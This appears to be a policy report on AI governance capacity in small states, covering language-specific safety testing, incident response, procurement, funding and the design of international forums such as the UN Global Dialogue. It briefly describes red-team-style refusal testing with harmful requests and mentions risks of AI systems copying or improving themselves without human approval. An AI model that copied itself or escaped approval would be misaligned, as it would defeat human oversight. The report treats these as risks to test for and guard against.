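Around 1.2 billion people rely on languages with little digital text, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. The UN panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building found large performance gaps in many of these languages and weaker safety protections in some. According to allAfrica, Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the affected languages include African languages and Caribbean creoles.

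A ministry can measure the safety gap without much equipment. Testers write 200 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as requests for help defrauding a pensioner. Native speakers translate them into the local language as people speak it, because with machine translation the results would also depend on the quality of the translation. The testers then send the original and translated requests to the model, and native speakers grade the answers to the translated ones.

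Suppose the model wrongly complies with 10 of the 200 requests in English and 50 of the 200 in the local language. The failure rate is 5 percent in English and 25 percent in the local language, and with samples of this size the difference is very unlikely to be chance. With only 20 requests in each language, one failure in English and five in the local language would give the same percentages, but the difference could easily be luck. The graders also need to separate real refusals from confused answers, because a model that fails to understand a dangerous request looks safe in this test but might also fail to understand a patient.

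Countries can get help with the language data. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier AI companies, governments and community groups, set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The text they signed, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, acknowledges that these people's languages are under-represented in the benchmarks developers use to test AI. The signatories want to make non-proprietary data available to everyone building AI, set benchmarks and get developers to use them.

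That would probably make models better, but it creates a problem for regulators. If a developer trains a model on published test questions, the model may do well on those and badly on similar ones. A ministry that contributes to an open benchmark should keep some of its questions secret for its own tests.

### Incident response

The capacity gap is clearest in the World Bank's 2026 count of incident response teams, which found 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Gill cited the count on 20 November, according to Global Issues. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so even if the six teams are all in different countries, about three-quarters of the group have none.

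The count doesn't measure how good the teams are. To test them, auditors can ring the emergency number at three in the morning. They can also check the log of the last drill to see how long it took someone to answer, reach the AI developer and order a system offline. A hospital should be able to show that its staff have worked a full day on the backup system.

A computer security team may also miss AI incidents that involve no attack. When a dosing system misreads a patient's dialect, the hospital may not think to call the security team, because nobody has broken in. Somebody has to be responsible for malfunctions too, and nurses have to know whom to call.

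### Procurement terms

Auditors can check the government's five largest AI contracts for four clauses: access to logs, a deadline for reporting faults, a right to switch the service off, and help with moving to another supplier. They should then ask when anybody last used one. Mottley's condition of sale would provide the right to switch the service off, but a ministry that has never used that right may discover in an emergency that switching off the model also locks doctors out of their patients' records. A planned trial at a quiet time would be a better way to find this out.

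A ministry can acquire AI without buying it, because suppliers sometimes add it to office software the ministry already uses. Auditors should therefore also check which older contracts let suppliers add AI features without asking.

This is probably the cheapest of the six gaps to close, because adding a clause to a contract costs little more than a lawyer's fee. A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for one small buyer, but several small states could agree on the same terms and decline to sign anything weaker.

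### Diplomacy

Good evidence would be that a delegate attended several meetings in a row with written instructions, proposed a sentence that was included in an outcome document, and gave a report that led to a decision at home.

The most quoted figure on diplomacy is that 118 countries take no part in major AI governance discussions. It appears in the UN panel's July 2026 report but probably comes from a 2024 count by a UN advisory body. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* reports that this body looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none and seven countries belonged to all.

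Attendance has since improved, with delegations from 163 countries at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He can hardly have meant this literally, because every UN member could take part in adopting the two AI resolutions of 2024. But many of the delegations were evidently new to specialised talks, and attending once does not amount to much diplomatic capacity.

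Small states also tend to overlook technical standards, which participants at a February 2026 meeting described as a "hidden power" in AI governance, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). An engineer on a standards committee may influence how developers test medical AI more than a minister's speech does. But standards work takes years, and few small states can spare an engineer for it.

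### An invented result

The table shows what auditors might find in an invented island state.

| Head | In the files | What the auditors found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | A data protection act | No section covers logs that a company holds abroad | 1 |
| Expert staff | An AI unit with six posts | Two people in post, both on a grant that ends in June | 1 |
| Model testing | A list of approved tools | One real test, in English only | 2 |
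| Incident response | A 24-hour emergency number | Nobody answered on Sunday | 1 |
| Procurement terms | A model contract | Two of five suppliers signed it; the health ministry once used it to get logs | 2 |
| Diplomacy | Seats at three forums | Three different people went and none wrote a report | 1 |

If an AI agent attacked a bank on a Sunday, this country's response would fail in the first hour because nobody would answer the phone. The country can fix that with a staff rota, and can write up its officials' next trip abroad, without help from an international forum. Outside help would be more useful for getting logs from foreign companies and for testing in the local language, so those are the requests to take to a forum.

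### Ways to supply what is missing

The General Assembly gave the UN scientific panel the job of informing capacity-building as well as assessing risks, according to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. The panel's main contribution so far is its brief of 22 November 2026. According to UNIN, the brief found that computing power, models and the number of people trained are only a partial measure of a country's capacity, because a country also needs to be able to evaluate and govern AI systems.

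According to Xinhua, the panel also found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity. This applies to governance too, since a good set of test questions in a local language can serve a hospital, a bank and a court, and remains useful when the next model comes out.

I am more cautious than the panel, which suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by building narrow systems or adapting open models, with guardrails on any frontier models they deploy. These measures work for systems a country chooses to install, but they don't protect it from an agent someone runs from abroad, so it needs incident response whichever approach it takes.

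The next table compares five ways to supply governance capacity. The entries are rough judgements, because Guterres's financing report gives no cost per trained official or per laboratory.

| Means | Cost to a small state | Time before it helps | Dependence on the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fellowships | Low if a donor pays the fees, but the ministry loses staff time | Weeks for a course, a year for a fellowship | Low afterwards, if the trainees stay |
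| Secondments | Up to one expert's salary, which the sender may pay | Almost none | High until a local colleague can take over |
| Shared regional testing centre | A yearly share, plus liaison staff | Probably two years or more | Low if members pay, but each depends on the others |
| Pooled computing power | A share of the bill, or nothing if a donor pays | Months to rent, years to build | High if one company supplies it |
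| Global fund | Staff time for applications and reports | Unknown, as the fund does not yet exist | High, since donors may not renew |

Training is the easiest kind of help to arrange and the hardest to judge. In his United Nations report, Guterres praises a five-module course from the German Agency for International Cooperation, in which officials work through scenarios and national case studies and draft procurement guidelines for AI. The content sounds useful. He also reports that over 87 percent of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", but dozens of officials can claim a part in a country's one national strategy, and he gives no comparison with officials who didn't take the course. The number of graduates who had since changed a contract or stopped a purchase would be more informative.

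A secondment can fill a gap almost at once. A tester on loan from a foreign safety institute could start testing a hospital's AI system in the first week, but will take the skill home unless a local official works alongside throughout. Sending an official abroad for a year is slower and leaves their post unfilled, but the official comes back knowing whom to call at the institute, which may matter as much as the training.

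Pooled computing power is less useful for governance than its prominence at Bridgetown suggests. To test a model that a foreign company hosts, a ministry sends it questions over the internet, and the company's processors do most of the computing. The ministry needs large computing resources mainly when it runs big open models itself. Most small states would benefit more from spending the money on people to write the questions and grade the answers.

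### A regional centre or a national unit: a worked example

Suppose a small state wants to test AI systems before its hospitals and banks buy them. Its own testing unit would cost $3 million a year (all figures here are invented). It could instead join fourteen other states in a regional centre that costs $9 million a year in total.

- One-fifteenth share of the centre: $9m ÷ 15 = $0.6m
- Liaison staff at home: $0.3m
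- Total: $0.9m
- Saving compared with a national unit: $2.1m a year

The saving would pay for an incident response team of about twenty people at $100,000 each. But if the centre can complete 60 tests a year, each member can choose only four, while a national unit might complete twelve. The regional option would then cost $225,000 per test and the national unit $250,000, so most of the saving would come from testing less.

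The cost per relevant result falls if neighbouring states buy the same products. If eight of the other members' 56 tests cover systems that this state also uses, it gets twelve relevant results for $0.9 million, or $75,000 each. The case for a regional centre therefore depends heavily on how much its members' purchases and languages overlap. A safety test in Jamaican Creole may be of little use for judging how safe a system is in Saint Lucia's French-based creole.

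Members also have to accept one another's methods, because the centre saves them nothing if each of the fifteen health ministries repeats the test its own way. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody, whereas with common testing methods "safety travels with the technology" (Global Issues, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026).

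The state gives up control, because it has one vote in fifteen on what the regional centre tests first and may have to fight for the right to publish an embarrassing result. It also gives up speed. Its own unit could start testing a hospital's suspect dosing system the same afternoon, while the centre might have a three-month queue. Meanwhile, the hospital would have to rely on its backup or keep using a system it no longer trusted. Members could reduce the delay by reserving some of the centre's staff for emergencies, though those staff would sometimes have little to do.

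Other members may also leave. If the centre's costs stayed the same, this state would pay a total of $1.2 million with ten members remaining, $2.55 million with four, and $3.3 million with three, which is more than a national unit costs. The centre would probably start to lose staff long before membership fell that low.

If a finance ministry cut the $0.3 million for liaison staff to save money, nobody at home would submit requests, check that the tests suited local conditions or explain the results to a regulator. The state would be paying $0.6 million a year for reports that nobody read. With or without liaison staff, it would need its own legal power to act on the reports, since the centre couldn't order a hospital to do anything.

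A state whose language no neighbour shares, or one with a very large banking sector, might reasonably pay for its own unit. For most small states, the regional centre looks like the better choice, provided they spend some of the savings on responding to incidents.

### The Global Fund and the money behind it

A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024, and Guterres proposed a design for it in his July 2025 report. He suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help a group of the least prepared countries move up one tier in two to four years. A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess the proposals.

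The United Nations report counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund spread $1 billion over all 92 for four years, each would get about $2.7 million a year. At the other extreme, $3 billion over two years would give each about $16 million a year. The lower amount wouldn't even pay for the national testing unit in the example, and the fund is supposed to cover skills, computing power, data and models. Guterres expects this basic capacity to help legislators and regulators write better rules, but the fund would mostly buy development capacity.

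The fund does not appear to have received any money yet. Guterres said in July 2026 that he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). It was still a proposal four months later in Bridgetown, allAfrica reported. Neither account mentions any sum pledged or paid. A donor may have made a promise in private, but a finance ministry should not budget for any money from the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

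Larger announcements deserve similar caution. At a summit on AI in Africa in early 2025, participants resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent. According to Guterres's report, several such announcements came without a clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recent announcements. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres takes as a model, is easier to judge because it has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

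Guterres also proposed that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in transactions. He cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Governments require passengers to pay that charge, but the technology companies could stop donating at any time.

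### The network of capacity-building centres

The UN-backed network of national centres has got further than the fund, partly because it requires less of its members. Guterres invited countries to create centres for sharing AI expertise and offer them to a common network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea in a joint call at the General Assembly. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, including Brazil, China, India, Rwanda and Slovakia, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

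The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, when representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its cooperation framework, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Less than two weeks later Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres.

The network is designed to rely heavily on contributions in kind, such as a university's teaching or a company's computing time. The hours of teaching or computing that members have delivered to countries that asked for them would therefore be a better measure of it than pledged cash. None of the accounts of the launch gives such a figure, and the network is still very new.

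Shen Jian, a Chinese diplomat at the launch, praised the network for promoting inclusive AI development, which again suggests that development capacity will come first. A ministry can find out what the network offers for governance by sending it a practical request, such as for help testing a hospital system in the local language by March. A reply offering only a webinar would suggest that the network doesn't provide that kind of help.

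### How capacity-building goes wrong

The most common failure is probably training officials for work they don't go on to do. They spend a week learning to investigate AI incidents, return to posts that involve no such work, and forget most of the training within a year. A final report that counts participants but names no position that any of them now holds is a sign of this failure. When several donors run similar courses, the same five officials may attend all of them, and each donor will count them separately. Guterres's report acknowledges the risk of duplication and competition between funds. A donor can avoid much of this by paying for a course only after the ministry has created posts that use the training.

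Some countries create the posts but fail to keep the people who fill them. If a ministry trains ten testers and 30 percent of those remaining leave each year, it will have about seven after one year, five after two and three after three. To keep ten, it has to train three new ones every year, so a single large grant won't be enough. If a list of former trainees shows more of them at consultancies and foreign AI companies than in the ministry, retention is clearly a problem.

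A country keeps some of the benefit when a tester moves to a local bank, since the bank may then report incidents sooner. Guterres suggests giving graduates incentives to stay and recruiting experts from the diaspora. Better pay would help, but a small state can rarely match an AI company's salaries. It should therefore have testers write down their methods before they leave.

Training by AI suppliers has a different weakness, because trainees may learn to test only the supplier's own models. Companies know their own models best, and Sangbu Kim of the World Bank has recommended that developing countries learn to defend themselves through red-team exercises with large technology firms, according to Digital Watch. But Guterres's report describes partnerships in which companies provide services cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry can still accept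 the training if it chooses the exercises itself and includes models from at least two suppliers.

Copied strategies are hard to spot because they often read well. A government without an AI strategy appears to lag in international rankings, and a consultant can produce one in weeks by adapting another country's. The adapted strategy may give duties to a regulator that doesn't exist, or overlook the language that most of the population speaks at home. Auditors can test a strategy by picking any action in it and asking which official will carry it out, by what date and with what money. If nobody knows, the strategy isn't ready to be put into practice.

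Borrowing from abroad can still save a lot of work. A contract clause that gave one hospital access to its supplier's logs may need only small changes to work in another country. The UN has opened a lab in Valencia to compare national policies and develop shared tools, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*. A small state might find usable examples at the lab.

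Donors can encourage copying without meaning to. Guterres wants the Global Fund for AI to tie grants to milestones, as the health fund does. If adopting a strategy counts as a milestone, many countries will adopt one to get the money. The fund could instead pay when a country's response team answers two unannounced night-time calls within ten minutes, a milestone the country couldn't meet by having a consultant write a document.

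## Choosing and designing the forum

A government that knows what to ask for also needs a forum to ask in, which can be an existing one or a new one it helps set up. Either way, it should consider the forum's purpose, who convenes it, who may take part, who sets the agenda, how speaking time is divided, what is public, who pays for travel, and what happens between meetings.

### Purpose and convener

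A forum's size should depend on its purpose. Suppose fifteen small states want AI developers to hand over logs within a day whenever an AI agent attacks a bank. To work out a procedure, they need bank regulators in a room with lawyers from perhaps ten companies for two days, and a crowd of 3,000 would get in the way. If the states mainly wanted every government to know that such attacks happen, a meeting of thirty people would reach too few governments.

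A forum can inform people, let them try out ideas or produce a commitment, but it is hard to do all three at once. Officials who may have to sign a text tend to guard their words. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, urged the organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue to make use of the freedom diplomats had to question and explore because nothing was being negotiated there. They also wanted the first two Dialogues to lead to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes for governments to negotiate. These aims conflict to some extent, because diplomats who expect a negotiation the following year will start protecting their positions early.

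The choice of convener affects who attends. A host government can move quickly and attract other leaders, but it picks the themes and the guests, and the next host may drop the subject. The UN can invite every country, though its members first have to agree on the rules. A non-profit organisation can bring together scientists from rival countries without needing diplomats to reach an agreement, but it needs a sponsor and cannot make binding decisions. Barbados and the UN convened the Bridgetown summit together, which gave a small state a say in the topic and the UN's help in attracting participants.

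A group of central banks would probably be the best convener for a forum on the bank logs. Central banks already supervise the banks that AI developers want as customers, so the developers would have a commercial reason to attend.

### Who gets in and who sets the agenda

Entry by invitation keeps a meeting small and lets the convener balance the guest list. The people left out will have less reason to trust the result, and a convener may simply invite its friends. Open registration takes the choice of guests away from the convener but favours people who can afford the trip.

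The UN Global Dialogue took a middle course. According to the United Nations, non-governmental participants needed accreditation as well as registration, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. The second rule makes it easier to know whom a speaker represents, but it would also keep out a nurse who had found a dangerous fault in a dosing system if her hospital chose not to send her. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, rates the Dialogue "partly open", meaning civil society groups face medium barriers to taking part.

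Control of the agenda is often more valuable than a speaking slot, because a delegate gains very little from speaking briefly on the wrong subject. The convener can set the agenda alone, which is quick. It can also give the job to an advisory group drawn from different sectors, or build the programme from sessions that participants propose. The Internet Governance Forum uses both an advisory group and participants' proposals, which gives outsiders a real chance to introduce a subject but produces a very long programme.

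A convener could also reserve part of the agenda, such as one session in four, for proposals from countries with no large AI company. The fifteen states could then get their bank logs discussed without first having to interest a major power in them.

### Speaking time and publicity

If each of 163 delegations reads a three-minute statement, the statements take just over eight hours. That fills a whole day of a two-day meeting before any company, scientist or campaigner has spoken or anyone has replied to anyone else.

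Camelli and de Mooij warned against filling the Dialogue with scripted statements. They suggested a few questions for each theme, short contributions and a moderator who looks for points of agreement and disagreement. This format is better for finding out what people think, but it favours confident speakers who are fluent in the working language. A minister from a small state may also need a formal statement to show voters and colleagues at home. The organisers can publish such statements in writing and use the meeting for discussion.

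Published statements also show anyone planning the next session where an argument is likely. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compared the statements from Geneva and found no reference to human rights in those by the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), Japan or Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights law.

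Many meetings work under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, used the rule on 23 July 2026 for a discussion of that summer's AI summits. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that speakers there described China's new AI organisation as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Few diplomats would be that frank in a publicly streamed meeting such as the Global Dialogue, which was shown on UN Web TV.

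Anonymity prevents readers from telling whether a remark came from a neutral expert or a rival government. A reasonable compromise is to publish the agenda and the names of participants and funders, while keeping individual remarks private. In the bank example, developers could describe past attacks in private, but the forum would have to publish the procedure for requesting logs so that a regulator who had not attended could use it.

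### Travel money and the months between meetings

Participants can pay their own way, or the convener or outside donors can pay for them. Self-funding is simplest, but it tends to favour people from rich countries and large organisations. A convener that pays can choose a more balanced group, if it has the money.

The UN Global Dialogue had no money set aside for travel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN to support the Dialogue "within existing resources", but lets states, companies and foundations offer travel support for participants from developing countries. Donors have to make this support public. Disclosure helps, but a company that chooses which campaigners to fly in can still leave out its critics. Donors could avoid suspicion of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose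 who travels.

Online participation is cheap, and it may be the only option for a delegate who cannot get a visa. It works less well across time zones. The Dialogue's discussion of safety began at 9 a.m. in Geneva, which was 3 a.m. in Barbados. Online delegates also miss corridor conversations, in which an official might learn which company lawyer handles requests for logs.

Between meetings, a forum may do nothing, run working groups, hold regional sessions or keep a permanent staff. The AI summits change hosts each time, so much of the organising knowledge leaves with the old host. The Dialogue changes its co-chairs every year but has a joint secretariat from several UN bodies. The fifteen states might get more from a monthly call between their contact people than from the annual meeting. The call costs almost nothing, and the people on it will already know one another when an attack comes.

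### Four designs compared

The table gives rough judgements on four common designs. "Speed" includes the time needed to arrange a meeting and the time before anyone can act on the results.

| Design | Reach | Candour | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit by invitation, such as Bletchley Park | Whoever the host invites | Low on stage, higher in private meetings | High: leaders can commit their governments on the spot | Depends on the host and the guest list |
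| Universal UN dialogue | Nearly all governments, and many organisations | Low: most speakers are on the record | Low: over ten months from resolution to first session | High among governments, lower among those with little time to speak |
| Open annual forum with national and regional branches, such as the Internet Governance Forum | Anyone, including people who never leave their own country | Medium | Low for decisions, since participants take none | High for openness, low for authority |
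| Small closed meeting, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety | A few dozen people | High | High: organisers need only weeks or months | Low unless others take up the results |

Small closed meetings can tackle subjects that governments find awkward, although they are easy to dismiss as private clubs. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, ministers in Seoul named models that copy themselves among the severe risks. The scientists may have influenced the ministers, but many other people shared the same concern.

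AI Safety Connect, another organiser of such meetings, holds them alongside larger events like the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, so officials already in town can attend without another flight. A small meeting also helped the UN Global Dialogue. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a two-hour meeting in New York, five months before the Dialogue met in Geneva, where ambassadors, UN officials, company representatives and campaigners discussed how to make the new process work. Small meetings like this become a problem when participants make the important decisions there and the open forum can only endorse them.

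The Internet Governance Forum's regional branches give it a different strength, because they reach people who would not attend a summit. The Africa Internet Governance Forum's *Africa IGF 2026* website lists separate tracks for young people, members of parliament and judges. That audience is useful for the bank logs, because parliaments would have to pass a law on access to the logs and judges would have to apply it. Because the main forum is permanent, organisers can also plan several years ahead without first campaigning for its survival.

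The Internet Governance Forum's size makes it hard to use. Its *IGF 2026 schedule* (2026) lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms over five days in Nairobi. A delegate who stayed in one room all week would see about 26 of them, or 7 percent. A large delegation can split up, but a lone official has to choose when useful sessions clash.

The Nairobi meeting opens on 14 December, and as of early December its only work on AI has been to publish a programme. APC (2026), a network of civil society groups, gives the subtitle of the meeting's theme as "Our Shared Responsibility", which commits nobody to anything. The meeting should be judged on more than its number of AI sessions, such as whether the next Global Dialogue takes up a request from it.

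Most small states could sensibly use a small meeting to work out a proposal and a universal forum to win support for it. A leaders' summit is worth the considerable expense when the proposal is ready and needs only the leaders' decision. The fifteen states could agree on a log procedure with ten companies in private, then publish it and invite other countries to object or join. If they began with 163 delegations, they would probably agree only on a general statement that information-sharing is important.

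### The first UN Global Dialogue

Under the General Assembly's resolution, the Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN meeting, and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its agenda can cover seven subjects, including safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models, but not military AI. Each year the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate this summary, which makes it quicker to produce but reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital.

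The first co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Neither country is a major AI power, so neither co-chair had a large domestic AI industry to protect.

Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a good reason to consult widely, since a forum planned by governments alone might have given safety less attention. But the people who send written submissions to the UN choose to take part and have strong interests in the subject, so we can't infer from their ranking what the public in any country wants.

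The co-chairs grouped the seven subjects into four themes and invited people to apply to lead the discussions. The call drew 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to the co-chairs' letter (United Nations, 2026). On 8 June, four weeks before the meeting, the co-chairs announced a minister and a non-governmental co-lead for each theme.

| Theme | Minister from | Other co-lead |
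|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and wider effects of AI | Gabon | Rashid Khan, co-founder of the AI company Yellow.ai |
| Capacity, access and digital foundations | Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, head of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, head of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded |
| Human rights, transparency and oversight | Spain | Linda Bonyo, founder of Lawyers Hub Africa |

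The co-leads were thoughtfully chosen. Three of the four ministers came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, and none of the eight co-leads represented the American or Chinese government or a company that builds frontier models. The drawback is that none of them could have changed how a frontier model works.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 111 of them new to AI discussions by Guterres's count. The co-chairs reported more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

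Other accounts give different totals. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, whereas Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 from over 100 countries. Some figures may count registrations and others attendance. Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), but even the highest country count falls short of the UN's full membership.

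The timetable shows how the organisers divided the most prominent speaking time.

- High-level sessions for governments: 2 hours + 1.5 hours = 210 minutes
- High-level session for other stakeholders: 60 minutes
- Governments that could speak for three minutes each: 70 of 163
- Organisations that could speak for three minutes each: 20 of more than 1,000

Governments therefore had about 78 percent of this time. This figure excludes the thematic discussions, where both groups could speak, and a closing session that mixed them. These sessions were probably better for exchange, but the organisers ran the thematic discussions two at a time. The discussions on safety and human rights took place at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them.

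The Dialogue did not produce a common view of AI safety. According to EJIL: Talk!, states often called for some coordination but said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The subject they shared most was access to the technology and the capacity to govern it. The co-chairs nevertheless reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

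At the Brookings discussion two weeks later, more than one participant saw the Geneva talks as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found them too abstract. Both views seem right, because delegates from a country attending its first specialised meeting on AI may learn a great deal from a general discussion that an expert would find boring.

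#### The limited part played by the United States

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe the US participation as working-level. The European Union sent Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, who warned of a race to the bottom.

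An adviser can report back to Washington but is unlikely to promise anything new. This limitation matters most for loss of control, where other countries can do little by themselves. The participants at Brookings agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to succeed if the United States engaged with it.

Countries can do other work without US help, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident or sharing test questions in local languages. A forum designer who wants more US involvement could start with a topic the US government already cares about. In June 2026, the US president ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that will work with companies to find and fix software weaknesses. Cyberattacks on banks would fit that interest much better than a general debate about global oversight.

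#### What civil society groups complained about

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups praised the co-chairs and called the meeting an important start. They also found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part, and that governments had few opportunities to talk directly with other participants.

Some of their complaints were about basic organisation. They asked the secretariat to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list and to make any panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted a clearer explanation of the co-chairs' and theme leaders' roles, a way for people who could not attend or speak to contribute, and help with visas, especially for people from the global South.

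The coalitions did not publish a count of refused visas or rejected speakers, so it is hard to know how common these problems were. The timetable supports their point about limited exchange, since non-governmental speakers got 22 percent of the time in the high-level sessions. In April, 32 organisations had asked for these speakers to get at least half of the time, in a letter published as Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

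Governments can reasonably answer that many of them represent millions of people, while a campaign group may represent only its staff and donors. That justifies giving governments the final decision on a text that will bind them. It is a weaker reason for limiting discussion at a non-binding forum, where a patient group might know more than a minister about how a hospital system fails.

### How powerful participants dominate an open forum

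Officially opening a forum to everyone does little for groups that lack the money or staff to attend. A large company can send one employee to the consultations, another to the drafting meetings and a third to informal dinners with ambassadors. A health ministry with only one AI official can't send that person to any of these without leaving their regular work undone. By the time the ministry sees a draft, the company may have commented on three versions.

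Companies also have information that others need. If only the developer can say whether it keeps logs for 30 days, everyone else has to negotiate on the basis of its answer. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages turn into political influence. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance say in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of AI data centre capacity, and they criticise the many AI summits for failing to deal with such concentration.

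Rich states have similar advantages, along with aid budgets. A delegate whose ministry hopes for a grant from another country may hesitate to criticise that country's proposal. Large campaign groups can dominate too, particularly if they have offices in Geneva or New York and staff who know the UN's procedures. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement before the Dialogue and were two of the five coalitions behind the later assessment. That isn't improper, but someone counting statements could mistake a few well-organised networks for many more independent groups.

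Counting the nationalities on a forum's speaker list is a start, but it is more useful to note who employs each speaker, who funds that employer and who paid for the flight. A panel with speakers from six countries may depend on one company's money. Brookings is a good example of disclosure. It names Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors and says they did not influence the findings, so readers can decide for themselves how much the funding matters.

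If the organisers publish each draft with the comments they received, a journalist or a member of parliament can find out who asked for a change. In the bank example, an early version might require developers to "hand over logs within 24 hours", while the final version might encourage them to "share relevant information in a timely manner". If the organisers publish only the final text, it will look as though everyone wanted the weaker wording.

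Several remedies are available, and most are cheap.

- Limit the number of speakers from the same country or organisation. The General Assembly already does this for the UN scientific panel, which may have no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, but it set no such limit for speakers at the Dialogue.
- Require speakers to disclose their funding. Panel members have to declare conflicts of interest, and the same form would work for a forum.
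- Reserve speaking time for groups that usually get little. The 32 organisations proposed rotating it, so that the same large groups would not take every slot.
- Send out documents at least seven working days ahead, as the same organisations asked. A small ministry may need all seven to get a legal opinion.
- Publish an account of how the organisers dealt with written comments, including the ones they rejected.
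- Give small delegations an independent technical adviser who can check what companies tell them.

Each remedy has a weakness. A company can pass money through a non-profit, and a trade association may fill places meant for "civil society". Reserved time does little good if ministers leave when it begins, so the 32 organisations also wanted a format that let governments and other participants respond to each other in real time.

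Excluding companies would usually be a mistake, because they hold the logs and understand the models. It is better for their engineers to answer questions in public and for nobody from the company to help write the conclusions. But if the procedure is voluntary, the companies have to agree to the final terms, so the fifteen states should expect some of the wording to be weaker than they would like.

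### Competing venues and the cost to small delegations

A diplomat working on AI could have spent six weeks of the summer of 2026 in meetings. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June and invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lunch with the leaders. The United States held a summit on technology supply chains on 25 and 26 June. The Global Dialogue followed in Geneva, overlapping with two other UN technology meetings there, and China opened its World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

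China used that conference to build up a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Its headquarters are tentatively planned for Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to work together on innovation and build their own AI capacity. Participants at Brookings noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises.

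The American initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June summit, where the United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Several participants at Brookings questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, given that it had no public plan. Neither initiative is mainly about safety, and neither gives civil society the role it has in the UN process.

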